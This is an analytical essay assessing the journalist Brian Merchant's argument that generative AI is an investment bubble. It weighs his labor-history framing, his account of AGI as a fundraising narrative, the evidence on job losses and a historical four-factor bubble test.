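# Brian Merchant's argument that AI is a speculative bubble

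## What does Brian Merchant mean when he calls AI a bubble?

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist and a critic of the AI industry. Between late 2024 and the autumn of 2025, he argued that investors had put more money into generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request) than it was likely to earn back. He wrote that AI companies kept attracting investment by promising machines that could do most human work. By the summer of 2025 he was calling this a bubble. The columnist Ed Zitron had already been making a bubble case since March 2024, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. Merchant came to the subject from labor history, which explains much of his version of the argument.

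### The Luddites

Merchant's 2023 book, *Blood in the Machine*, is about the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Their name has become an insult for people who fear technology or don't understand it. Merchant thinks this gets them wrong. In *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast episode hosted by Jon Bateman, he said the Luddites were skilled people who worked at home or in small shops, used machines every day and modified their own equipment.

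The Luddites objected to a particular use of machines. Merchant's example is the wide frame, a variant of the ordinary stocking frame. A good knitter made a stocking in one piece. The wide frame let a less skilled worker quickly make two pieces of cloth and stitch them together, but the seam soon gave way. It was hardly a technical advance, but it let owners undercut the craftsmen. The owners also ignored laws that required a seven-year apprenticeship and set standards for the cloth. The workers asked Parliament to enforce these laws and add a minimum wage, but Parliament refused and repealed the laws.

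Merchant reads AI in the same way, asking what managers can do with it, which may have little to do with how good it is. His newsletter, also called *Blood in the Machine*, has over 45,000 subscribers, and he describes it as "for everyone Silicon Valley is happening to." One of its series, *AI Killed My Job*, publishes workers' own accounts. He has heard from hundreds of workers, though he admits that they are a self-selected group. Illustrators and copywriters tell him that the steepest losses are in work the public never sees, such as art for internal presentations, where a picture 60 or 70 percent as good will do.

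Merchant argues that AI is a bubble and that it is already taking illustrators' work. These positions seem to conflict, because the textile machines that ruined many craftsmen also made fortunes for mill owners. They fit together only if a tool can be good enough to replace workers and still lose money for the companies that built it. That can happen for as long as investors cover the losses, which is roughly the situation he describes.

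### More money in than out

On a WIRED podcast in the autumn of 2025, Merchant defined a bubble as a boom in which more money goes into a technology than it ever returns in revenue and profit. Most economists would say instead that a bubble occurs when people pay far more for a share or a house than its future earnings can justify, often because they expect to sell it for more. Merchant's definition doesn't involve share prices, only the total money invested in a technology and the total it earns over its whole life.

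"Revenue and profit" combines two measures that can give opposite answers. Suppose investors put $100 billion into AI companies, which take in $120 billion from customers and spend $90 billion of that on electricity, staff and other running costs. Revenue has exceeded the investment, so by that measure there was no bubble, but only $30 billion is left to pay investors back, which leaves them $70 billion short. Profit is surely the measure that matters to investors, and it is a demanding one for AI because the models cost money to run every time someone uses them.

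The word "ever" also means that a bubble in this sense can be confirmed only after the earnings have mostly come in or the investors have given up. Merchant was therefore making a forecast when he called AI a bubble in 2025, and a rise or fall in share prices wouldn't settle whether he was right. Market signals were mixed in November 2026. Early in the month, a crash wiped out some $3 trillion in market value. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes the crash to doubts that AI revenue would match the investment, though others blamed the midterm elections. Two weeks later Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, sold shares to the public despite heavy losses. *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (Global Rift, 2026) describes the sale as the largest such offering in history.

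A useful technology can still be a bubble. The Argument uses the usual example, the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, to explain what people like Zitron mean. The internet was going to be a big deal, but investors lost fortunes on companies that never earned the money back. Showing that AI works doesn't refute Merchant, because he agrees that it works for some things. He told Bateman that there isn't much debate over whether AI can write code, and that he uses Google Translate himself. He likes the case of a tourist in Japan who can now read the buttons on a ramen machine, because that traveler was never going to hire an interpreter, so nobody loses work.

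Merchant's doubts are about the return on investment in AI. Someone has to check the code, security holes may slip in, and a system that is wrong a few percent of the time may be fine for one task and useless for another. By July 2026, coding agents could do more than the "rote code" he says AI handles decently. His doubts about the return still apply, though, because even a very capable system can cost more to build and run than customers will pay for it.

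### Four claims

Merchant tends to run his case together as one story. It contains four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest:

1. Spending on AI has outrun the revenue from it.
2. Promises of automated jobs and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most things a human can, sustain that spending.
3. The boom matches the pattern of past technology bubbles.
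4. A crash would hurt people far outside Silicon Valley.

The gap between spending and revenue is the evidence most directly relevant to his definition, but it doesn't by itself show that AI is a bubble. Any large construction project spends before it earns, as a railway does while its track is being laid. Merchant also needs a reason to think the gap won't close, and he looks for one by comparing AI with earlier bubbles. In his October 2025 WIRED article, he makes this comparison using a four-factor test from two scholars of bubbles.

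The claim about promises instead explains why investors keep putting in money when revenue gives them little reason to. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that they will lose money, because some ventures funded on extravagant stories have later succeeded.

The harm a crash would cause makes it important to know whether AI is a bubble, but it isn't evidence either way. In an August 2025 newsletter, Merchant wrote that AI investment was propping up the US economy. If he is right, people who never chose to buy shares in an AI company would lose jobs and savings if that investment suddenly stopped, even if AI later earned back every dollar. He hasn't said when such a crash would happen.

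### Cheap money and the need for a new product

In *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, Merchant described how the boom began. His account starts with interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve kept near zero for seven years after the 2008 financial crisis. Safe investments then paid almost nothing, which pushed investors toward riskier ones. Low rates also raise the value of companies whose profits are far in the future. A dollar of profit due in ten years is worth about 82 cents today at an interest rate of 2 percent, but only about 61 cents at 5 percent.

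In those years a start-up could raise money on scale and a good story. Merchant's examples are Uber, the ride-hailing company, and WeWork, which rented out shared offices. Both lost money year after year while promising to remake an industry. He sees OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a continuation of this pattern. Apple made grand sales pitches, but it also sold hardware in shops. Uber had a popular app and "fuzzy" math. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no business model, and as late as 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience that it had never made any revenue and had no plans to.

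Then interest rates rose and investment in start-ups slowed. According to Merchant, the industry now noticed that it hadn't had a real hit for years. Google, Facebook and the iPhone were more than a decade old. Three heavily promoted attempts at another hit failed in quick succession: cryptocurrencies; Web3, a plan to rebuild online services on the technology behind cryptocurrencies; and the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds after which Facebook's owner renamed itself Meta. Layoffs followed in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT arrived amid these layoffs, at the end of 2022, and gave Silicon Valley something to sell. Merchant writes that "the business model, it could safely be assumed, would come later."

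Merchant's account is convincing for 2022 but less so for the years before. He dates the end of free money from December 2015, when the Federal Reserve first raised rates and OpenAI launched. Those early increases were small and slow, and WeWork raised most of its billions after them. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve cut rates back to near zero, and 2021 was a record year for American venture capital, with crypto among the main beneficiaries. The squeeze he describes really began in March 2022. FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, collapsed that November, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His point about motive looks stronger with the later date, because many investors and skilled workers needed somewhere new to put their money and effort at the same time, though that doesn't settle whether AI was a bad choice.

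Of Merchant's two examples, WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023, but Uber reported its first full-year operating profit for that year. A company can rely for a decade on investors who believe its story and still turn out to have a viable business, so the lack of a business model at the start is weak evidence of a bubble.

Merchant told Bateman that Uber used its venture capital to enter cities and squeeze out competitors, then raised prices once they had gone. He thinks AI companies have the same freedom from ordinary business pressure, and that this is why nobody yet knows how much work AI can automate economically. The point deserves more attention than he gives it. If investors are covering part of the cost, customers are buying at a discount, and their enthusiasm doesn't show how much they would buy at full price. Uber's strategy may also be hard to copy, because it depended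 on rivals leaving, and several AI companies sell products that can substitute for one another.

### What he said, and when

The word "bubble" came fairly late. The main statements up to the autumn of 2025 are these:

- December 2024: the AI Now report. Its introduction speaks of a "boom" and describes business models that companies put together in haste, to pay for computing and to pacify investors. Much of the rest is a history of AGI as a sales term.
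- August 2025: the newsletter on AI and the US economy, in which he calls AI a bubble outright.
- October 2025: the WIRED article, where he sets AI beside earlier technology bubbles.
- Autumn 2025: the WIRED podcast, with the definition.

In 2026 Merchant returned to the subjects of work and inequality. His May newsletter, *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (2026), presents AI as an extension of an unfair economy and an "accelerant" of its inequality. In September, he wrote in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that the mass unemployment AI executives had been forecasting for three years had arrived, "kind of," though AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing them.

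The same month, an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and announced that almost everyone at the leading labs thought AI might kill everybody. Merchant (2026) flatly rejected the prediction in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*. A day later, in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026), he asked how much of this talk was "doom marketing." That suspicion is consistent with his view that grand claims about AI help to sell it, but it fits this case badly, because Coxon was quitting and accusing his employer of irresponsibility, and safety researchers still at Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they shared his worry.

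The best evidence of where Merchant stands on the bubble is his July interview with Bateman, in which he neither repeats the claim nor takes it back. He still holds several of its premises. He calls the market "rather distorted," says AI companies have "unfathomable amounts of money" and don't need profits soon, and wonders when the bill will come due. He also thinks enthusiasm may be fading among executives who pushed AI on their staff for fear of missing out and now find they have overspent.

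Merchant's verdict has softened. Asked how far automation will go, he says that in ten years AI could be a foundation of the average corporate office or something more peripheral, and that he doesn't know which. He also leaves open whether it will ever be cost-efficient. By his own definition, the answers to these questions determine whether AI is a bubble, and in 2025 he wrote as if he knew them. The interview is limited evidence that he has changed his mind, since Bateman was asking about labor and never raised the subject of a bubble. Still, someone who heard only the interview would think Merchant considers the matter unsettled.

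## How does he say promises of AGI and automated jobs keep the money coming?

Merchant opens his AI Now report with an example of OpenAI raising money on the promise of AGI. In the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman on stage how OpenAI planned to earn money. Altman said he had no idea, but that OpenAI had made its investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, he told them he really believed it.

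The rest of the report describes how that promise turned into a business. Talk of AGI attracts investors, who fund research so expensive that the company soon needs a lot of revenue. It seeks that revenue from employers who want to spend less on labor. The talk of AGI makes the offer to employers more believable, and their contracts help bring in the next round of investment.

### How AGI became a sales term

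The computer scientist John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the name "artificial intelligence" to raise money for a summer study in 1956. Mark Gubrud coined "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a less commercial reason, to distinguish a general machine from the narrow "expert systems" of the day. Merchant thinks that by the 2010s "AI" had become too familiar to excite investors, and that "AGI" replaced it as the term that did.

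OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement used the phrase "human-level AI," not "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI." Merchant traces AGI's use through the company's later announcements and asks what the company needed at the time of each one.

In February 2018 OpenAI announced that Elon Musk, probably its largest early donor, was leaving. In April it published a charter that put AGI at the center of its mission and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's leaders had already concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year, more than they could raise as a nonprofit. In March 2019 they set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit.

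That July Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI put "beneficial AGI" in the headline of its announcement. OpenAI imagined a machine with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach, and said it would cover its costs by licensing some "pre-AGI technologies." That phrase fits Merchant's reading well because it presents ordinary commercial software as an early step toward something much bigger.

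In March 2023 Microsoft researchers published a paper reporting "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Merchant points out that Microsoft had its own GPT-based products to promote, and that ChatGPT's growth was perhaps leveling off. A year later the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of copying her voice. The company responded by announcing a safety committee and a new model on its "path to AGI." Merchant takes the announcement as an attempt to blunt the scandal.

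His last example is OpenAI's five-level scale from July 2024, which the company planned to show to investors. The scale runs from chatbots at Level 1 to AI that can do the work of an entire organization at Level 5. Analysts at Goldman Sachs and the venture firm Sequoia had just questioned whether the spending on AI would pay off, and some corporate customers were disappointed. Merchant reads the scale as a message to these customers that AGI was still coming, so they shouldn't cancel their contracts.

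### What employers are buying

One estimate from early 2023 put the cost of running ChatGPT at $700,000 a day. To cover such costs, OpenAI sold subscriptions to the public and access to developers, opened an app store and considered advertising. It estimated that large business customers were the most valuable. The biggest was the consulting firm PwC, which bought access for 101,000 people.

Merchant compares the pitch to these customers with Uber's. Uber talked about disruption and hoped to profit by lowering the cost of drivers, much as AI companies talk about AGI and offer to lower the cost of office work. Warnings about AI's effect on jobs can also help sell it. In March 2023, OpenAI employees coauthored a paper on how many jobs language models might affect. The press reported it as a warning, but a manager could also read it as evidence that the product worked.

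Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much starker warning in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), saying AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He said he wanted to jolt the government into preparing. Merchant answered in his newsletter that the "AI jobs apocalypse" was for the bosses. Partners at a law firm, for example, may well be interested in a forecast that frightens their junior lawyers.

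Merchant traces the appeal back to the first factory owners, who dreamed of a fully automated factory that would produce goods without workers who could tire or protest. He thinks AGI is to AI researchers what this factory is to executives, an ideal that "may or may not be achievable" but attracts money anyway. He ends the report by joking that Altman never had to build AGI to ask it how to make money, because the answer had been clear from the start.

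The argument treats investors and business customers as one audience, though. Investors are paying for a machine that doesn't exist yet, so they can't test it, and grand talk might keep them interested for years. It is unlikely to hold disappointed customers for long, because they can try the product for a few months and then stop paying. Merchant seems to have expected this. While warning that "another tech bubble is being rapidly inflated," he wrote that companies might drop the technology en masse once their trials ended.

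### Does the timing show a motive?

Between 2018 and 2024 OpenAI was nearly always raising money, launching something or defending itself, so almost any statement about AGI would have come close to some commercial need. To show a pattern, Merchant would also have to count the deals that came without talk of AGI. His own timeline includes one, the $10 billion partnership that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in January 2023. He notes that the announcement didn't mention AGI.

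Merchant also says Microsoft had good reasons to invest in OpenAI that had little to do with AGI. The deal was a hedge against Google, much of the money was credit on Microsoft's own cloud service, and Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's sales. He concludes that Microsoft would profit from nearly any outcome, so it didn't need much faith that Altman could build AGI.

Another problem is that Merchant counts opposite statements as marketing. In January 2024 Altman said AGI would "change the world much less than we think." Merchant suggests that Altman was lowering expectations because corporate customers were getting frustrated. That may be true, but if both promoting AGI and playing it down count as marketing, nothing Altman could say would count against Merchant's theory.

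In Altman's own account, though, OpenAI's leaders believed in AGI first and looked for capital because of it. He says they were trying to plan a path to AGI in early 2017, worked out how much computing power it might take, and only then realized how much money they needed. OpenAI published this account in 2024 during a dispute with Musk, so it is hardly neutral, but Merchant quotes it without offering evidence against it.

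Merchant claims that talk of AGI helps companies sell products and raise money. He also makes a stronger claim, that it is only sales talk. When he writes that it is "immaterial" whether people at OpenAI believe in the risks of AI, and that many clearly do, he commits himself only to the weaker claim. But soon afterwards he says that by 2024 AGI had become "purely a marketing term, disconnected entirely from the research sphere." His evidence is that OpenAI promoted a customer-support start-up called MavenAGI. This shows that someone used the term loosely, but not that researchers had stopped trying to build AGI.

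The weaker claim is hard to doubt, since Altman told investors AGI was how they would get their money back. But to argue that AI is a bubble, Merchant also has to show that this promise led investors to put in money they would otherwise have kept. His closest evidence is Microsoft's public statement in 2024 that it was comfortable with Altman's vision and with spending billions before it saw a profit.

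### When the insiders mean it

Merchant applied the same reasoning to fear in a 2023 Los Angeles Times column, which Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes. He wrote that a company selling "fearsome power" needn't worry about scaring off customers.

The extinction warnings of September 2026 tested this idea. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote in a post that Merchant reproduced, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. If so, the stronger claim that such warnings are marketing is harder to defend, because people who exaggerate to sell something do it in public. Two more AI researchers then quit and gave similar warnings, though they had little to gain from their former employers' sales.

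Merchant doesn't accuse the people who warn of an AI catastrophe of lying. He once spent a weekend at one of their conferences, and he reports that many in the industry put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. He thinks they are wrong about where the danger lies. AI has helped produce kill lists and replace workers because people directed it to, he argues, so we should worry about the people and companies deploying it. He still uses "doom marketing" to describe how such warnings impress investors, customers and governments.

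Merchant also asks why anyone who believed the warnings about AI would keep building it. The question is fair, but it doesn't show that the people giving the warnings are insincere. Altman gave one answer in an email to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He doubted that anyone could stop the development of AI, and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email fits both a sincere and a self-interested reading, since Altman was proposing that the two of them start a lab.

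The weaker claim still holds, because even a sincere warning can persuade an investor that the technology is powerful. But after September 2026, Merchant can no longer claim that AGI is purely a marketing term.

### Overhyped, and still costing people work

Merchant thinks AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, but he also reports that many people are losing work to them. He says managers decide who loses work, and they can act on what AI companies promise even if the products fall short. When Bateman and Merchant spoke in July 2026, Merchant brought up "AI washing," Altman's term for when companies make layoffs they wanted anyway and blame AI.

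Pay cuts can work the same way. Many translators now spend their time checking machine output, and an employer can say this takes less skill and should cost less. Merchant told Charter, a publication about work, that companies still need people to correct the output and "duct tape" it into their systems, but that bosses call this work unskilled. He also thinks the mere presence of AI helps managers, because workers who might have asked for a raise or joined a union know the boss can point to it.

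Much of his evidence comes from *AI Killed My Job*, his series of workers' accounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the series had covered tech workers, translators and artists before Merchant added 12 copywriters in December 2025. One copywriter had expected to have a full career and be able to give other people jobs, but ended up editing AI-generated text.

The series is good evidence of how the harm happens, but it can't measure how common the harm is because the contributors volunteered. A freelancer whose client stops calling may not know why.

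Bateman objected that if AI is mainly an excuse for layoffs and the technology then flops, the damage should end fairly quickly. Merchant replied that he wouldn't call the technology useless. If he is right, the harm could outlast a crash. A trained model still works after its maker's shares have collapsed, and a translator who has left the trade might not earn the old rates after returning. But a crash could help some workers, since surviving AI companies might have to raise their prices.

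The Swedish payments company Klarna, an early OpenAI customer, is an example of a partial recovery. It announced that AI would replace 700 call-center workers, but months later it was offering customer-service work to people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality." According to Charter, the new work was gig work, and Klarna kept the chatbot.

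### What agents can do, and what has happened to jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as designing a product, building a game or analyzing data. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The paper came out in October 2025, the same month as Merchant's WIRED article, and its results supported his doubts about automation.

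Thirteen months later, in results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 matched a professional on 41.3 percent of these projects. On the 230 projects that the researchers keep private for testing, that would be a rise from about 6 successes to about 95. This result is the strongest evidence against the view that job replacement is mainly hype. In 2024 Merchant had called the long-term promise of cutting costs with generative AI "deeply dubious," partly because the software was so unreliable.

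A job is more than a series of such projects, however. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with other people, which is a large part of most jobs. A client also has to find out which three-fifths of the results aren't good enough. But many employers will accept work below the index's standard, as Merchant's illustrators found. That is how illustrators could be losing work to AI in 2025 even though the best agents failed almost every project on the index.

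*Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, the economist in the title, found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. The unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude were doing no worse than others. This supports Merchant against Amodei's forecast. It also counts against the idea that Anthropic talks up job losses to sell its products, since its own economist was publicly playing them down.

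McCrory did find weaker hiring of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) cites payroll data from Stanford economists that show a sharper change, with employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fields falling 16 percent in just over a year. These findings are compatible with McCrory's because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't raise any occupation's unemployment rate.

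Call centers provide some of the best evidence of replacement so far. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, found that global call-center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row. Before that, it hadn't fallen year over year since at least 2009. The decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which doesn't prove that they caused it. But in middle-income countries, call-center employment stalled or shrank after ChatGPT appeared while other office work kept growing, so a general slump can't explain the change there.

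The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still expanding. The industry employed about 1.9 million people there in 2025, though that figure covers much more than call centers. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, describes rapid growth in overseas call centers. Both could be right without contradicting Revelio Labs, because the global decline began in rich countries and companies may be moving some of the remaining work to cheaper ones.

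A global fall of about 5 percent in under three years is far short of the apocalypse that AI executives have forecast, but it is hard to dismiss as hype, and the drop was steepest in the most recent quarter. Of the workers in middle-income countries who left for other jobs, only about one in nine moved into the better-paid office roles that were still growing. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

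## Does AI fit the pattern of past technology bubbles?

In his October 2025 WIRED article, Merchant compares AI with earlier bubbles using a test from Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, business professors at the University of Maryland. For their book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), they examined 58 major innovations from roughly 1850 to 1970 to find out why some set off wild speculation and others didn't.

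They included the quiet cases on purpose. If every horse that won the Triple Crown ate a lot of oats, they point out, that means little until you know what the losers ate. Radio had a boom and a crash, while insulin, for all it did for sick children, had neither. Goldfarb and Kirsch read old newspapers to learn what investors believed at the time, and concluded that four factors make a bubble more likely:

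- Uncertainty about how anyone will make money from the technology, and who will.
- Pure plays, companies whose fate depends on the innovation and whose shares investors can buy.
- Novice investors, who lack the expertise to judge what they are buying.
- Coordinating narratives, stories that lead many investors to bet the same way at the same time.

Merchant did the article's analysis of AI against the four factors himself, then went through them with Goldfarb. On a scale from 0 to 8, Goldfarb gave AI an 8, presumably two points for each factor.

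### The same lamps in two cities

Goldfarb and Kirsch introduce their factors with arc lighting, an early form of electric light. On April 29, 1879, the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve lamps that people could see for miles. Nobody knew how to turn this into a business. Electricity meters didn't exist yet, and a company might charge by the lamp, charge a subscription, or make its money on bulbs. In Cleveland the funding came from rich local businessmen with personal ties to Brush, and their shares hardly traded. Perhaps forty dubious lighting ventures also tried to raise money there, apparently with little success.

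London had the same lamps and the same uncertainty as New York, but a much more open stock exchange. Commissions were lower, and the exchange would list any company that people wanted to trade. Traders settled their accounts only every two weeks, so they could buy shares they couldn't afford. In the first five months of 1882, investors put £7 million into British electrical companies. In mid-May, Brush's British company lost £600,000 in market value in three days.

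Merchant uses arc lighting to illustrate uncertainty, but its prospects were just as uncertain in Cleveland, which had no bubble, as in London, which did. The difference was that small investors could buy in more easily in London. Merchant's evidence about AI is weakest on how easily small investors can buy in.

### Uncertainty and the story

Radio is Merchant's other example of uncertainty. In the early 1920s, department stores ran broadcasts to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) ran them to sell radio sets. An investor could bet on stations, sets or broadcasting equipment. Goldfarb and Kirsch think this kind of uncertainty pushes up prices across a whole sector, because each theory about where the profits will appear attracts its own investors. There was less to speculate about with the telephone, because it was clear who would profit once the US Supreme Court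 had upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents.

Merchant went over the factors again in November 2025 on a podcast with Justin Hendrix (2025), *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* He called the uncertainty around AI "off the charts." Goldfarb had told him that a few years into a new technology, people usually have some idea of how it will earn money, but that this was still fairly unclear for AI. No AI company has anything like Bell's patent. Merchant is surely right about this factor, and the doubt has lasted. In *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) said he was "surprisingly uncertain" whether AI was a bubble.

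But investors who don't know what a technology will earn can also guess too low, as Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, concedes in Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025). He expects errors in both directions but thinks people lean toward optimism. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to expect large errors, but a weaker reason to expect overestimates.

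On the narrative factor, Merchant compares ChatGPT to Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic. Goldfarb and Kirsch count 127 share offerings by airlines and aircraft companies in the wave that followed the flight. They found no comparable event for polyester or the laser, neither of which had a boom and bust. Merchant argues that ChatGPT played the same role as the flight because it was a demonstration anyone could try, and it persuaded very different investors that they were looking at the future. He says the promise of AGI then kept those investors together. He adds that some may not have believed it but didn't want to have stayed out if it came true.

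Merchant's comparison is strongest on the uncertainty over how AI will make money. Goldfarb and Kirsch think bubbles are rarer when everyone expects a technology to make money in the same way, and a machine that can do any job could make money in any number of ways. The historian Lee Vinsel told Tech Brew that bubbles are most likely around technologies that people call "transformative" from the start, a description that fits AI well. But ChatGPT was not followed by a wave of public stock offerings. The best-known AI start-ups stayed private for years, and most people couldn't buy their shares.

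### Who could buy in

Goldfarb and Kirsch use Tesla to explain pure plays. General Motors also makes electric cars, but an investor excited about electric cars would rather own stock in Tesla, whose fortunes depend on them. Merchant names Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, as the main AI equivalent. When he wrote, Nvidia made up roughly 8 percent of the value of the US stock market. He concedes that the public could invest in few other pure plays. One was CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and had gone public that March.

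The concession matters more than it seems to, because Goldfarb and Kirsch write that speculation can't take hold in a technology if the companies behind it have broadly diversified businesses. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, which were doing most of the spending on data centers, have such businesses. Someone who bought Google shares in 2025, for example, was mostly investing in an advertising business.

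The evidence on novice investors is weaker still. Merchant reports that retail traders (individuals who buy for themselves) put nearly $30 billion into Nvidia in 2024. That is around 1 percent of the company's value at the end of that year, which was about $3.3 trillion. The 8 percent figure does mean that ordinary people were exposed, since anyone with $100 in a fund that tracks the whole US market had about $8 in Nvidia. But most of them never chose Nvidia or heard a story about it, so they could lose money in a crash without having helped to cause the boom.

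Goldfarb and Kirsch have better numbers for the dot-com years. Venture capital firms with less than five years in the business made 10 percent of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 percent by 2000. Customers of the online broker E*Trade were more than seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as customers of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch. Similar figures for AI would help Merchant's case considerably.

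Instead he stretches "novice" to cover everyone. Goldfarb and Kirsch partly support this in a note to their book, where they also count experienced investors as novices if they are new to a type of asset and overestimate how much it resembles what they know. But they don't go as far as Merchant, and say that a biotechnology investor who moves into nanotechnology may behave quite sensibly. And if everyone is a novice when a technology is new, we can't use this factor to distinguish AI from insulin.

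Merchant partly acknowledged the problem when he told Hendrix that pure plays and novices were perhaps "not quite at the gargantuan scale" of the other two factors. That is hard to reconcile with a score of 8 out of 8, unless a factor gets full marks just for being clearly present.

Both factors grew stronger in 2026. Anthropic filed on October 26 to go public and sold shares the next month, so anyone with a trading app can now invest in a company that does little except AI. Those buyers get almost no say in how it runs. Under the structure in Anthropic's filing, a trust elects most of the board, and one share held for the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything else. OpenAI had also planned an offering but had postponed it by July. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* put the expected value of each company at around $1 trillion. When Merchant wrote, AI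 start-ups were financed as the lamps were in Cleveland, but they are now moving toward selling shares to the public, as happened in London.

### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Before that, the public had a less visible link to the private companies, through their deals with publicly traded ones. In September 2025 Nvidia announced it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill its new data centers with Nvidia's chips. Sarah West, a co-director of the AI Now Institute, told Hendrix that Nvidia was in effect writing OpenAI a check for each gigawatt of capacity OpenAI brought online. OpenAI also agreed to buy chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, and got the right to acquire about 10 percent of AMD as it bought them. Years earlier, Microsoft had paid for much of its stake in OpenAI with credit on its own cloud service.

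Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but it has swapped chips for shares, and no money has come in from anyone else. The trade may turn out well if the customer goes on to earn plenty from its own users, but otherwise the sales were never a sign of real demand. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles from 1825 to 2000* (2025), a blog post, quotes a comparison of such deals with the dot-com era, when telecom companies lent customers the money to buy equipment.

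Circular financing, which isn't one of Goldfarb and Kirsch's factors, helps explain why the shortage of publicly traded pure-play AI companies mattered less than it might have. Someone who owned Nvidia shares in 2025 was partly betting on OpenAI. In *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), Odlyzko describes the deals as "creative finance" that technology companies use to keep raising money for data centers and chips. West adds that many of these deals leave local utilities and taxpayers to bear the cost if things go wrong.

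In February 2026 Nvidia replaced its original plan with a more ordinary deal, putting $30 billion into OpenAI as part of a larger funding round. But Nvidia is still financially tied to OpenAI. Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have all counted rises in the value of their holdings in start-ups as income. If OpenAI had to sell shares at a lower price, all three companies would have to report losses.

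### What a score of 8 can show

Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices invested and a recognizable story accompanied it. Those are two of their four factors, so finding them in past bubbles tells us little. The definition also requires a bust, which AI hadn't had as of October 2025, so AI could not yet be called a bubble under it, regardless of its score on the four factors.

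Goldfarb and Kirsch tested the framework on cases they hadn't used to build it. They fixed the four factors, then applied them to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic surgery. *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a press release from the professors' own Robert H. Smith School of Business, claims that the factors helped separate speculation from reasonable risk "in every instance." Goldfarb and Kirsch are more careful. They write that a bubble may fail to form even when every factor is present, and they end one chapter with technologies that should have produced bubbles by their theory but didn't.

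They also scored those 30 cases knowing how each had ended. Amateurs who bought dot-com shares are easier to remember than amateurs who bought into something that never crashed. AI is a fairer test because Goldfarb scored it before the outcome was known.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles from 1825 to 2000* found bubbles in 37 of 51 major innovations. If nearly three in four lead to a bubble, that rate alone would be reason to expect one in AI, even without considering the four factors. A score of 8 ought to raise the odds further, but it is hard to say by how much.

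Goldfarb's earlier forecasts have a mixed record. In a 2019 Maryland Today interview, *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, he saw a bubble forming in machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's models, and thought Tesla, Uber and perhaps Lyft were overvalued. Kirsch said in the same interview that, if they took their own advice, the lesson of their book was "Don't believe this book." Lyft's shares did fall far below their IPO price, but Tesla's rose more than twentyfold by the end of 2025. Goldfarb may still prove right about Tesla and machine learning, but an investor who acted on his view would have missed a major stock-market boom.

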